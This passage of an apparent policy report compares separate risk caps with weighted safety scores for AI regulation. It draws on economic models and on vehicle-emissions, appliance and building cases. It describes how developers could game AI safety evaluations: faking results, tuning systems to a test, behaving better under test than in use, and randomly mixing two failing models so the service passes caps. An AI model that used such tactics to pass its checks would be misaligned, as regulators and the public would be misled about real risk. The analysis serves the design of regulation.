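Under the score, the developer does nothing about dangerous instructions. If they are given more weight, the developer still starts with leaks until that weight exceeds ten times the weight on leaks, and then it starts with dangerous instructions. In practice each further point usually costs more than the last, so a developer would do some of both. If the cost of another point rises in proportion to the points already cut, and dangerous instructions remain ten times as expensive, the developer ends at about 2.7 for leaks and 9.3 for dangerous instructions, which is less extreme but still very uneven.

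As with the two factories' pollution, the saving counts as gaming only if the weights are wrong. If a point of dangerous instructions does five times as much harm as a point of leaks, total harm falls from 60 to 36 under the caps but only to 52 under the score. Caps protect the public better when the regulator is unsure of the weights, but they cost the developer more whether or not that doubt is justified.

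Under either design, the developer stops reducing leaks as soon as it passes, even though going from 6 and 6 to zero would cost only another $6 million.

### Rewarding only joint success

A capped standard resembles a pay scheme with a single reward for succeeding at everything. MacDonald and Marx (2001), in *Adverse Specialization*, studied when an employer should pay this way. In their model, the worker sees the tasks as substitutes and would rather concentrate on one, but the employer sees them as complements and values success at one task more if the worker also succeeds at another. The best pay scheme reserves the large rewards for success at several tasks together, so that the worker also treats the tasks as complements.

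Suppose a team has 100 days to prepare for two tests, and its percentage chance of passing each test equals the number of days it spends on that test. If each pass earns $1 million, every way of dividing the time earns $1 million on average, so a team that slightly prefers working on one test will work only on that one. If the team instead earns $4 million for passing both tests and nothing otherwise, dividing its time evenly gives it a 25 percent chance of success, which is also worth $1 million on average, while spending all 100 days on one test earns nothing. The drawback is that even a team that divides its time evenly fails three times out of four.

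The argument supports caps only where risks are complements. A filter that stops a chatbot from explaining in English how to make a poison is of little use if the chatbot still explains it in French, so it makes sense to require success in both languages. Leaks and unequal error rates are different, since preventing a leak is worth about as much whether or not the system treats groups equally. A regulator may still want separate caps on these two risks because they harm different people, but MacDonald and Marx's argument does not justify those caps.

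Unlike a capped standard, their best scheme is also typically "nonmonotone", meaning that a better result can sometimes earn less. A regulator could hardly reject a system because it had become safer.

### Metrics that developers can distort

So far the developer has neglected some risks but reported honest results. Ball (2019), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, considers people who change a measurement without changing the quality it is supposed to measure. For example, borrowers can raise their credit scores by spreading the same spending over more cards, though this does not make them more likely to repay.

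In Ball's model, each measured result is the sum of a true level and a distortion. The effort needed to distort a result rises with the square of the distortion, and some people can distort with less effort than others. The more weight a metric has in the score, the more everyone distorts it.

Ball's result implies that a regulator should give less weight to metrics that some developers can manipulate more than others, which are not necessarily the metrics that are easiest to manipulate. If every developer can make its leak rate look two points lower than it is, the regulator can add two points back. But if one developer can take off four points and another none, the regulator can't tell whether a measured rate of 5 is a true 5 or a true 9.

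The adjustment to the weights can be fairly small. Ball's equations for two equally informative metrics give each a weight of 0.33 if nobody can distort them. If people's ability to distort varies moderately, and by the same amount, on both metrics, a decision-maker who commits to a rule in advance should lower both weights to about 0.31. If ability varies twice as much on the second metric, the weights should be about 0.33 and 0.26. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, similarly conclude that a decision-maker using a single metric should commit to treating it as less informative than it looks. Ball also cites a field experiment by Björkegren and colleagues in which a rule that accounted for manipulation did better than one that ignored it.

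Commitment matters because people distort a metric less when the decision-maker responds to it less strongly. The metric then becomes more reliable, which tempts the decision-maker to rely on it more. Ball shows that an agency that only supplies scores to others can reduce this problem by hiding the separate results. This conflicts with the advice to publish every result beside the total, but a regulator that has fixed its rule in law can safely publish the separate results because it cannot change its response to them. Keeping the weights secret is a less certain remedy. It may discourage manipulation, but if developers guess the weights differently, their distortions will vary more, which may make the scores less accurate.

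Ball assumes the decision-maker uses linear rules and that a person's ability to distort is unrelated to their true quality. The second assumption is doubtful for AI, because a laboratory with excellent engineers may be better both at making systems safe and at tuning them to a test. The decisions in Ball's model also lie on a sliding scale, like the interest rate on a loan, so his weights may not be best for a regulator that only passes or fails a system.

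Ball does not study caps, but under a score, unlike under separate caps, one unreliable metric weakens the protection against every other risk. Suppose again that the regulator either caps leaks and dangerous instructions at 6 each or limits their sum to 12, and that a developer learns to make its leak rate look like zero. The cap on leaks is then worthless, but dangerous instructions still cannot exceed 6. Under the score, the developer can raise dangerous instructions to 12 because its leaks appear to be zero.

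Reducing the weight on leaks limits this damage. If leaks have half the weight of dangerous instructions and the limit is 9, an honest system at 6 on both measures still just passes. A developer that fakes a leak rate of zero can now raise dangerous instructions only to 9, which is better than 12 but still well above the cap.

### Pass marks that allow for cheating

Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, study a test with one metric and a decision to approve or reject, which is closer to a cap. Their main example is a car maker that installs software to lower a car's emissions during official tests, as some manufacturers have done. The regulator does not see the falsification but knows what it costs. The paper shows that the regulator should often set the pass mark stricter than the standard it wants met.

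Suppose the regulator wants to approve systems whose true risk is 6 or less. Approval is worth $10 million to any developer, and faking the result costs $5 million per point. If the pass mark is 6, every developer whose system is at 8 or less can afford to fake a pass. If the regulator moves the pass mark to 4, the choices are:

| True risk | Points to fake | Cost | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
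| 4 | 0 | $0 | Passes honestly |
| 5 | 1 | $5 million | Fakes the result and passes |
| 6 | 2 | $10 million | Fakes the result, just breaks even and passes |
| 7 | 3 | $15 million | Gives up |

The regulator gets the outcome it wanted, but only because developers with acceptable systems cheat. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this "productive falsification" and prove that the best test has to induce it. In practice, though, a developer with a true risk of 5 that refuses to fake its results would fail, while a competitor at 6 that fakes them would pass. A regulator would also struggle to explain to a court that it set the pass mark at 4 because it expected firms with acceptable systems to lie.

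The result is worse when faking is cheap. If it costs $1 million per point, a developer at 7 can fake a perfect zero for $7 million and still gain from approval, so no pass mark is strict enough to stop it. The best test therefore approves some systems whose developers honestly report too much risk: 30 percent of those at 7, 20 percent of those at 8 and 10 percent of those at 9. A developer at 7 then gains $3 million on average whether it is honest or fakes a zero, so it has no reason to fake. At still lower costs, the regulator also has to reject some acceptable systems at random. If faking is free, the test has no value, and the regulator must approve or reject every system based on what it already knew.

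These results depend on the regulator knowing the cost of faking, and on that cost being the same for all developers with the same true risk. They also assume that faking a large improvement in one step costs no more than faking it in several smaller ones. In Ball's model, by contrast, the cost differs between people, and only each person knows their own. If AI regulators are in that position, they will not know how much stricter to make the pass mark.

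Detecting manipulation helps most when faking is easy. If faking takes no effort or expense, the regulator can learn nothing from the test without such detection. A regulator that can see how far a developer has altered its results can discount them, which discourages manipulation even without a fine. Perez-Richet and Skreta show that this requires a test with more than two possible results, so that a suspicious pass can count for less than a clean one. An AI regulator might, for example, require further tests after a suspicious pass.

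### Deterring every unsafe provider and keeping every safe one

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) examines when a regulator can keep all non-compliant AI systems off the market without excluding any compliant ones. The paper assumes two limits on what the regulator knows. Providers know how they built and trained their systems, while the regulator sees only the outputs. The regulator also sees outputs for only a limited number of test questions, so a non-compliant system may pass by luck and a compliant one may fail.

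The regulator in the model charges a fee to enter the market and offers a set of licences, rather than trying to catch every bad system. Each licence ties the most a provider can earn to its test results. A provider enters only if it expects to earn more than the fee. The rule works perfectly if no non-compliant provider can expect to recover the fee under any licence and every compliant provider can expect a profit under at least one.

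In the simplest version, a provider earns a fixed amount from a licence if its system passes a test and nothing if it fails. If a pass is worth $1 billion and an unsafe system passes 5 percent of the time, taking the test is worth $50 million on average, so a fee below that will attract unsafe systems. Singh and colleagues illustrate this with a fee equal to 15 percent of what a pass is worth. If more than 15 percent of non-compliant systems pass, all their providers enter. If the test is so strict that fewer than 15 percent of compliant systems pass, the providers of compliant systems leave too. An error rate that statisticians would consider low can therefore be far too high for a valuable market, whether the regulator uses caps or a score.

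The main theorem is that a perfect set of licences exists if and only if the set of non-compliant systems is closed and convex. Convex means that any mixture of non-compliant systems is also non-compliant, such as a service that randomly sends some requests to one non-compliant system and the rest to another. Closed means that the set includes its boundary, so a system exactly on the limit has to count as non-compliant. Closedness matters little in practice, because the regulator can move the limit very slightly.

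Convexity is necessary because a provider's expected earnings from a mixture of systems are the average of those from its parts. If a provider would lose money under a licence with either of two systems, it would also lose money with any mixture of them. When a mixture of two non-compliant systems is compliant, the regulator must therefore either exclude the mixture or offer a licence that makes both it and at least one of the non-compliant systems profitable.

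Convexity is also sufficient if the set is closed. For every compliant system, the regulator can then weight the test evidence so that this system falls on one side of a line and all the non-compliant systems fall on the other. It can turn these weights into a licence under which non-compliant providers at best break even, while the compliant one makes a profit.

A list of caps usually does not meet the condition that a mixture of non-compliant systems must also be non-compliant. Each cap meets it on its own, but a system is non-compliant if it breaks any cap, and a mixture of two systems that break different caps may break neither. A weighted sum with one limit meets the condition because the total for a mixture is the average of the totals for its parts.

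### The mixing example

Suppose a developer has two models and the regulator measures two risks. Model A causes the first kind of harm in 1 percent of tests and the second in 9 percent, while model B's rates are reversed. The developer can release either model, or a service that sends each request to A or B at random.

| | First risk | Second risk | Caps of 6 | Sum limited to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
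| Model A | 1 | 9 | Fails | 10, fails |
| Model B | 9 | 1 | Fails | 10, fails |
| Even mixture | 5 | 5 | Passes | 10, fails |

Any service that sends between 37.5 and 62.5 percent of requests to A meets both caps. All three systems have the same weighted score, so mixing doesn't improve it.

The score looks strong here partly because its limit is strict. If the limit were 11, all three systems would pass, and the developer could release model A alone with a rate of 9 percent on the second risk. A developer has less need to mix models under a score because a single model's good result on one risk can already offset its bad result on another.

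Designs that combine caps and scores share the weakness of caps, because a mixture of two failing models can pass. One such design limits the root mean square of the results, which gives high values extra influence. It is about 6.4 for both A and B but 5 for the mixture, so with a limit of 6, both models fail and the mixture passes. Loose caps of 8 combined with a limit of 10 on the sum give the same outcomes. Apart from ties at the boundary, a weighted sum with a single limit is the only kind of rule under which mixtures of failing systems always fail and mixtures of passing systems always pass. A single cap on one risk counts as such a sum, with weights of zero on everything else, so caps create the problem only when there are two or more.

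### Simulations and remedies

Singh and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation with three possible kinds of test result. The regulator prohibits three patterns. Each produces two kinds of result 35 percent of the time each and the third kind 30 percent of the time, and the less frequent kind is different in each pattern. A provider that mixes the three patterns equally produces each kind of result a third of the time. If the regulator compares the provider with each prohibited pattern separately, it finds no match and grants a licence. The provider stays out if the regulator also prohibits every mixture of the patterns, because no licence on offer is then profitable.

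The simulation illustrates how the theorem works, but it is weak evidence about developers' behaviour. Singh and colleagues chose the patterns and the provider's strategy, and the prohibited results do not represent any particular harm. They do not show that a real developer would find mixing cheaper than improving its model.

One of their remedies is to prohibit every mixture of prohibited systems. In the example with caps of 6, this would rule out any system whose two risks add up to 6 or more. A system at 3.5 on both risks is well inside the caps, but it would fail because a developer could get the same results by mixing a system at 7 and 0 with one at 0 and 7. The remedy replaces the caps with a very strict weighted score and rejects many systems the regulator meant to allow.

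A second remedy is to replace the troublesome metric. For instance, the regulator could set a minimum for the weighted average accuracy across all groups, rather than for the accuracy of the group that a system serves worst. This satisfies the theorem, but good results for a large group can then make up for bad results for a small one.

Singh and colleagues also tested licences on image models that distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. In the training pictures, 95 percent of the waterbirds appear against water, so a model can get most answers right by looking at the background. They treated a conventionally trained model, and every mixture of it with random guessing, as non-compliant. A second model, trained to do better on its worst group of pictures, counted as compliant. After 300 test pictures had set the baseline, the compliant model's licence grew to the maximum value of 250, while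 the other model's never recovered its fee of 15. The difference came from difficult pictures, such as waterbirds on land. But the regulator in this experiment defined non-compliance using the model it had to keep out, which a real regulator could seldom do.

In another experiment, the regulator allowed a gap of up to 60 percentage points between two groups' rates of positive predictions. Each provider bet its fee on its own system. The stake grew when the system treated a pair of people from different groups alike and shrank when it treated them differently. This kept out unfair systems without a list of prohibited ones, because their providers could not expect to make a profit. But some compliant providers with a gap of 50 points also stayed out. Compliant providers began to take part when their gap was about 45 points.

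Singh and colleagues assume that providers maximise their expected profit, but acknowledge that real providers may avoid risks, make mistakes or cooperate with one another. They also warn that high entry costs may favour large companies. A fee of $50 million would deter a small laboratory with a safe system more readily than a company that expected to earn billions.

### When an average is good enough

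The mixture of A and B meets the caps in use as well as in the test. For each risk, it causes 5 harms per 100 requests that test that risk, and the regulator accepts fewer than 6. Singh and colleagues object that the provider has not improved the underlying models, but a performance standard lets the provider choose how to meet it. If the regulator cares only about how often each harm occurs, the mixture complies and the provider is not gaming the standard.

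The average understates the risk if people can try again. Suppose the second risk is dangerous instructions, and that A answers the same 9 percent of dangerous questions every time while B answers only 1 percent. A criminal who asks each question five times has a 97 percent chance of reaching A at least once, and can therefore get answers to roughly 9 percent of the questions, nearly twice the measured rate. If the first risk is also a form of misuse, the same criminal can exploit B's weakness there, so the mixture is worse than either model alone.

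A regulator could keep the caps and deal with this by having testers ask each question five times and count it as failed if any answer is harmful. The mixture would then score about 9 percent on both risks and fail. A developer might respond by sending all of one user's requests to the same model, so the testers would also need several accounts.

Averages can also hide unequal treatment. If the developer sends paying customers to A and everyone else to B, each group always faces a 9 percent rate on one of the risks. The overall average may be enough to assess a random leak of trivial data, but it is not enough to assess misuse or harms that fall repeatedly on the same people.

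The theorem also rests on two more basic assumptions, that the test evidence accurately represents how the system behaves and that the regulator's requirement is the right one. If the weights understate a harm, or if the system behaves better in the test than in use, a weighted score can satisfy the theorem and still admit dangerous systems. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a poorly chosen requirement could give "false legitimacy" to weak standards.

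### Caps on each component

The obvious way to counter mixing is to apply the caps to every model in the service. In the example, A and B would both fail, and the developer could not pass by combining them. This would keep the separate protection that caps give, whereas both remedies proposed by Singh and colleagues would weaken or replace it.

But the regulator would need to know which models a service contains and which one answered each request. Singh and colleagues assume that the regulator can see only the outputs. A developer allowed to describe its own components could call the whole mixture one model. It might also train a single new model to imitate the mixture, and the component and the product would then be the same. Even a single model can be uneven in the same way, if it is safe in one language and unsafe in another.

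Caps on components can also prohibit useful designs. Suppose the developer stops choosing at random and sends every request that raises the first risk to A and every request that raises the second to B. The service now has a rate of 1 percent on both risks, far better than the caps require. Each model would still fail a test that included both kinds of request. A fairer rule would test each component on the kinds of request it receives. This would reject the random mixture, in which both models receive everything, and accept the specialised one. The regulator would also have to check that the developer does not change the routing after the test.

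### Predictions for each form of gaming

The models imply the following predictions for developers that respond mainly to cost. The entries for caps and scores go partly beyond the models, because only Singh and colleagues directly compare these kinds of rules.

| | Separate caps | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Prevented between measured risks, but not towards risks that nobody measures | Likely whenever costs differ, and harmful if the weights are wrong |
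| Bunching | On each cap that is costly to beat | On the total, with varied results on each risk |
| Mixing | Can turn failures into a pass | Cannot turn failures into a pass |
| Test-specific tuning | Defeats the cap on the metric that the developer tunes | Also makes room for more harm on other risks |

Bunching should be easier to see under caps than under a weighted score. In the cost example, developers that start above both caps all stop at 6 and 6. Under the score, developers with different costs stop at different points with the same total. Random variation in tests would blur the pattern, because a careful developer aims somewhat below the limit to avoid failing by chance.

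Results that cluster just inside a limit could come from honest or dishonest developers. In Perez-Richet and Skreta's model, developers that fake their results land exactly on the pass mark, because faking a higher result would take more effort and gain them nothing. An honest developer that stopped improving at the cap would have the same measured result. To tell them apart, a regulator would have to retest the systems under conditions the developers could not predict.

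## What happened when vehicles, appliances and buildings were judged by results

Researchers exposed the best-known case of gaming a capped standard by retesting cars in conditions the manufacturer could not predict. American law caps a diesel car's emissions of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, in an official laboratory test. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars of model years 2009 to 2016 in the United States with software that recognised the test. The software turned the emissions controls fully on during the test and weakened them in normal driving, when some cars emitted up to 40 times the standard.

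An official emissions test is easy to recognise because the car stands on rollers and follows a published sequence of speeds while nobody turns the steering wheel. According to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, Volkswagen's software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure to detect the test.

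The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel car emissions on American roads. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how they fitted portable instruments to two Volkswagens and a BMW. The limit was 0.043 grams of NOx per kilometre. Both Volkswagens met it in the laboratory, but on the road one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The BMW mostly stayed within the limit on the road too, so the limit was not impossible to meet.

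These results led EPA and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) to investigate. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* says Volkswagen admitted using the software in September 2015, after the two agencies demanded an explanation. By then the official test had failed to detect it for at least six years.

Volkswagen later agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to resolve civil claims, or about $7,300 per car, on top of a separate multi-billion-dollar settlement. But once engineers have written such software, copying it into another car costs almost nothing. In the falsification model described earlier, no pass mark is strict enough when faking costs so little, so a tighter NOx cap would not have helped unless someone also looked for the software.

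### A cap that applied only in the laboratory

Volkswagen's American cars were a small part of the problem. ICCT (2014) analysed 97 road trips by 15 modern diesel cars, covering 6,400 kilometres, and found that they emitted on average about seven times the newest European limit. A later study of the world's main diesel markets estimated that cars and other light diesel vehicles emitted 2.3 times their limits on the road. According to the Climate and Clean Air Coalition's *New study quantifies global health, environmental impacts*, it also estimated that diesel emissions above the limits caused 11,400 deaths in the European Union in 2015, about six in ten of them because of light vehicles, and 1,100 in the United States, mostly because of lorries and buses.

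Much of the European excess may have been legal. In July 2026 the High Court decided the main legal questions in *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), which covers claims by about 1.6 million people in England and Wales against Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Renault and other manufacturers. Both sides agreed that the cars, made between 2012 and 2017, did not have to meet the NOx limits outside the official test. The claimants therefore had to rely on the ban on "defeat devices", which the court read narrowly. It held that a defeat device must sense the test and have the purpose of making the emissions controls work better during it, so controls that merely work less well on the road do not qualify.

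On that reading, the court rejected most of the allegations but found against a coolant temperature device in some Mercedes cars and a fuel-injection strategy in some Peugeots and Citroëns. It said that a broader definition would have caught more devices, including some in cars from each of the lead manufacturers. Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026) reports that the claimants' lawyers thought the ruling much narrower than the law applied elsewhere in Europe and were considering an appeal. The manufacturers argue that emissions controls may legitimately work differently in some conditions, and the law allows exceptions to protect the engine and keep the car safe.

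The dispute shows how much the wording of a cap matters. The European cap for the newer of these cars, 0.08 grams per kilometre, legally applied only to a test result, so the public had to rely on a separate rule about software for protection from pollution on the road.

Regulators have since made the tests harder to recognise. EPA announced in September 2015 that it would screen for defeat devices. The European Union had begun preparing a road test before the scandal, and from 2017 new models had to pass one with portable instruments on board. Traffic and weather make each trip different, so software cannot identify the test just by looking for a fixed sequence of speeds. But European legislators at first allowed cars to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road.

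### Averages across a fleet

Under European law, every diesel car has to meet the NOx cap, but the carbon dioxide limit applies to the average emissions of all the new cars a manufacturer sells in a year. A manufacturer can therefore sell a large car that emits far more than the limit if it also sells enough cars that emit less.

Fleet averaging offsets one car's result against another's on the same harm, so nobody has to decide how much cleaner air makes up for a warmer climate. Fleet averages can therefore show what happens when a regulator adds up measurements that firms can influence, but not whether people would accept more of one kind of harm in return for less of another.

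*On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) compared official laboratory figures with fuel use on the road. Cars registered in 2001 had real emissions 4 percent above the official figure. By 2016 the gap had reached about 37 percent. Some gap is normal, because people drive fast, carry luggage and use air conditioning. If it had stayed the same, the regulator could have set a lower target to make up for it. But drivers' habits can hardly have changed enough in 15 years to explain a ninefold increase, and the old test gave manufacturers considerable freedom in how they prepared a car for it.

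A more realistic test replaced the old one from 2017. Drivers' own fuel records suggested a gap of only about 8 percent for cars registered in 2018, but it then began to grow again. Since 2021, new cars have also had to carry meters that record how much fuel they use. Díaz and colleagues analysed data from nearly 8 million of them:

| Year of registration | Petrol and diesel cars, including ordinary hybrids | Plug-in hybrids |
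|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% above the official figure | 265% above |
| 2022 | 18% above | 323% above |
| 2023 | 19% above | 401% above |

Estimates of how far real-world emissions exceed test results vary somewhat for ordinary cars. Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions* gives the European Commission's first official figures, which were 23.7 percent for petrol cars registered in 2021 and 18.1 percent for diesels. Differences in method could not explain the gap for plug-in hybrids.

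### Why plug-in hybrids look so clean

A plug-in hybrid has a battery that the owner can charge from the mains and an engine for when the battery runs down. Its official emissions figure depends on the utility factor, which is the share of driving assumed to be electric. Suppose a car emits nothing in electric mode and 150 grams per kilometre otherwise. If the regulator assumes 84 percent electric driving, the official figure is 16 percent of 150, or 24 grams per kilometre.

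The campaign group Transport & Environment (T&E) says the European formula assumed that plug-in hybrids registered between 2021 and 2023 drove electrically 84 percent of the time, but that the real share was 27 percent. At that share, the car in the example would emit about 110 grams per kilometre. T&E also found that plug-in hybrids emit 68 grams per kilometre even in electric mode, because the motor is often too weak and the engine has to help. Including those emissions would bring the example to about 128 grams.

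The latest data look worse. T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* compares two years of registrations:

| Year of registration | Official average (grams per km) | Average on the road (grams per km) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 28 | 138 |
| 2024 | 24 | 145 |

The measured result improved while the real result got worse. This is gaming in this report's sense, although no manufacturer needed secret software to do it. A larger battery lowers the official figure whether or not the owner charges it. T&E campaigns for electric cars, but its figures come from official data on 220,000 vehicles. Díaz and colleagues found similar results for the previous year.

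When a standard applies to a fleet average, an understated rating for one car lets the manufacturer sell others that emit more. According to The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating*, a plug-in hybrid that emits 145 grams counts as 24 towards its manufacturer's target. Suppose a manufacturer has a target of 100 and sells only petrol cars rated at 140. It can comply by making plug-in hybrids 35 percent of its sales, which lowers its official average by 29 percent, to 99. If the petrol cars emit 19 percent more than their rating, average emissions on the road fall by only about 5 percent, from 167 to 159.

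Something similar has happened across Europe, where official average emissions of new cars fell by 28 percent between 2018 and 2023 while real emissions fell by an estimated 15 percent, according to Díaz and colleagues. Nearly all of the real improvement came from battery electric cars. Among cars with a combustion engine, official emissions fell by 16 percent and real emissions by 1 percent.

The regulator can use data from the fuel meters to correct this. The newest dataset described by the European Environment Agency covers 9.9 million cars and vans, and the European Commission must consider using such data to adjust each manufacturer's results from 2030. The Commission says national authorities must also check official figures by testing cars already in use.

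But manufacturers may lobby against a correction. They wanted to cancel a stricter utility factor due in late November 2026. Potter reports in *EU Freezes Tougher Plug-In Hybrid Emissions Rules Until 2030* that the Commission instead proposed to keep the existing factor until 2030 for plug-in hybrids with an electric range of at least 80 kilometres. The Commission promised to base later revisions on real driving.

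Legislators may also give manufacturers more ways to offset emissions. In November 2026, a committee of the European Parliament backed a draft under which credits for low-carbon steel made in Europe could compensate for part of a fleet's exhaust emissions in 2035. The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers scale back 2035 car CO2 reduction targets amid industry pressure* (2026) reports a ceiling of 7.5 percent of the 2021 reference level. Steel credits may be good climate policy, since carbon dioxide does the same harm whether it comes from a steelworks or a car, but they would add another quantity that somebody has to measure honestly.

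### Who gains from a false rating

Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, studied the European rules and concluded that car buyers on the whole gain from gaming. Buyers pay for more fuel than the official figures said they would need, and false ratings lead some of them to choose the wrong car. But gaming costs manufacturers less than improving an engine, and they pass part of the saving on through lower prices.

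A buyer can be deceived by a false rating and still come out ahead. Suppose a real improvement would add €1,000 to the cost of a car and save its owner €600 in fuel, while faking the improvement costs €50. If the manufacturer passes on the full €950 difference, the buyer of the falsely rated car pays €600 more for fuel but is still €350 better off. This is most likely to happen when the rule is strict, because manufacturers would have good reason to make improvements that save more in fuel than they cost even without a rule.

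In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, the effect on prices was about ten times as large as the harm from badly informed choices, over a wide range of assumptions. They also calculated that a rule of this kind roughly triples what a single firm gains by gaming when all its rivals are honest.

The result comes from simulations and covers only the people who buy cars. The rule is meant to protect everyone affected by climate change, and they are worse off when real emissions do not fall. If buyers and manufacturers both gain, neither has much reason to report the gaming, so a regulator cannot rely on customer complaints to discover it. Regulators could face the same problem with an AI system that has a false safety record if the people it endangers are not its users.

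### Limits with steps

Gaming a limit need not involve a false measurement. The United States taxes new cars with poor fuel economy under the Gas Guzzler Tax, which rises in steps. Economists call such a step a notch, because a tiny change in the product brings a sudden change in the tax. R&D World gives the difference between 22.4 and 22.5 miles per gallon as an example. The top step works like this:

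| Fuel economy (miles per gallon) | Fuel used in 10,000 miles | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| 21.5 | 465 gallons | $1,000 |
| 22.4 | 446 gallons | $1,000 |
| 22.5 | 444 gallons | None |

Raising a car's fuel economy from 21.5 to 22.4 miles per gallon saves its owner 19 gallons every 10,000 miles but doesn't reduce the manufacturer's tax. Raising it by another 0.1 miles per gallon saves only 2 more gallons but removes the whole $1,000 tax.

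In *Car notches*, Sallee and Slemrod (2012) found that manufacturers adjust fuel-economy ratings precisely enough to land on the favourable side of a step. If manufacturers ignored the steps, about as many cars would land just below a step as just above it. Sallee and Slemrod found the same with the labels that American cars must carry, which round fuel economy to a whole number, so a car at 24.5 is advertised as 25 and a car at 24.4 as 24.

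Some of this is real engineering, and a car that moves from 22.4 to 22.5 does use slightly less fuel. But engineers spend their effort on cars that happen to be near a step, when the same effort might have saved more fuel in other cars. A tax that rose smoothly with fuel use would avoid this problem, but a regulator that has to allow or refuse a product cannot, because permission to sell is itself the largest step.

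Energy Star, a voluntary American label for efficient appliances, has a single threshold. *Bunching with the Stars* (Houde, 2022) studies how firms respond to it, mainly in refrigerators. According to an earlier summary of the results, manufacturers offer many models that just meet the requirement, and charge extra for them. The extra charge matches what the average buyer is willing to pay for certification, so on average buyers gain little from the label itself, and most of its value goes to the firms.

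A refrigerator that beats the requirement by a wide margin gets the same label as one that barely meets it. Houde warns in *The Incidence of Coarse Certification* that such a label may crowd out the best products. It may also bring poor products up to the requirement. Bunching at the requirement does not by itself show which effect is larger, because that depends on what manufacturers would have sold without the label.

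Under a weighted score, results would bunch at a cutoff in the total instead, and a score with several bands, like a star rating, would have a cutoff for each band. Bunching therefore gives little reason to choose between capping risks separately and adding them up.

### Leaky buildings in New Zealand

The cars and refrigerators could be tested before anyone bought them. New Zealand's experience with houses shows what can go wrong when the results appear only years later. Before the 1990s, the country's building rules prescribed how to build. Layton explains in *Regulating the Building Industry* that a performance-based code replaced them on 1 January 1993 to encourage innovation and make construction more efficient.

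The new code required walls to keep out water that could cause damage, and let builders decide how. Many builders fixed smooth cladding directly to the timber frames of houses. Rain that got behind the cladding could not drain, and the frames rotted.

*Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) cites a PricewaterhouseCoopers estimate that put the financial liability at 11.3 billion New Zealand dollars, about 6 percent of the country's annual output. Other estimates went as high as 33 billion, assuming an average of 300,000 dollars to repair or replace each of 110,000 homes. Owners, rather than laboratories, discovered the problem when their walls began to rot.

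This could happen without anyone cheating. An inspector looking at a new wall can't see how it will hold up over ten winters. Under the code, the structural parts of a house were expected to last at least 50 years, so the official who approved a design had to predict its durability rather than measure it. When a design used a new type of cladding, the official also had little experience on which to base that prediction.

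*Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* distinguishes this kind of uncertainty from ordinary risk. An insurer can price a risk if it knows how often similar walls have leaked, but not if nobody has used the combination of materials for long. The system relied on insurance and lawsuits to discourage bad building, but neither revealed the main causes of leaks in time. Local authorities also applied the code separately, and information about failures was slow to reach the people who could have changed the rules.

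Earlier reviews oversimplified the failure by blaming the performance-based law. *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* reports that New Zealand kept the performance-based approach when it replaced the system in 2004, but in a more conservative form. Prescriptive rules also contributed to the failure. In the 1990s, official standards that listed acceptable materials began to allow untreated timber in wall frames. Untreated timber rots much faster when it gets wet, so builders who followed those standards exactly made the damage worse.

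### When a regulator can measure the result

Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, argues that performance-based rules work badly when regulators cannot adequately define, measure or monitor performance. He does not reject them, but notes that the case for them is still largely theoretical, with little evidence of how well they work. He also warns against generalising, since performance standards differ in how precisely they state the result, how close that result is to the real goal and who must prove compliance.

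The products discussed so far differ mainly in how much a tester can learn before sale:

| Product | What matters | What a tester can measure before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle brakes | Stopping distance | Almost all of it |
| Refrigerators | Electricity use in a kitchen | Most of it, since a refrigerator does much the same in every kitchen |
| Diesel cars | NOx on the road | Emissions in the test, which may differ greatly from those on the road |
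| Plug-in hybrids | Carbon dioxide on the road | Emissions in each mode, but not how often owners will charge the car |
| House walls | Decades without rot | Very little |

For the walls, a prescriptive rule would probably have done better. An inspector can check in a few minutes whether the cladding has a drainage gap behind it or whether the timber has been treated. Such a rule would have excluded some good designs, but that loss looks small beside 11 billion dollars. However, the rule would have had to require the right things, which was not guaranteed, since untreated timber had been officially approved.

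For diesel cars, a rule that prescribed equipment would have achieved little. Volkswagen's cars would all have passed an inspection for the required parts, because they already contained equipment that could meet the limit, as their laboratory results showed. Software made that equipment less effective on the road. The American ban on defeat devices, a different kind of prescriptive rule, did help. It forbids a kind of design whatever the test result, so the authorities had a clear offence to prosecute once researchers had found the excess emissions.

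Europe's carbon dioxide limits for cars are an example in favour of judging results. Legislators adopted the first limits in 2009, when few people drove electric cars. If they had required a particular engine technology, they might well have chosen efficient diesels. Instead, they limited the average emissions of each manufacturer's fleet, which let manufacturers switch to electric cars later. Electric cars account for nearly all of the fall in real emissions since 2018, though subsidies and other policies also encouraged the switch.

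### What follows for caps and scores

These cases give only indirect evidence about whether to cap each risk separately or combine them in a weighted score, because none of the regulators tried both designs on the same product. Much of the cheating also involved gaming the test, which both designs depend on. Volkswagen's software would have worked just as well if NOx had been one item in a weighted score.

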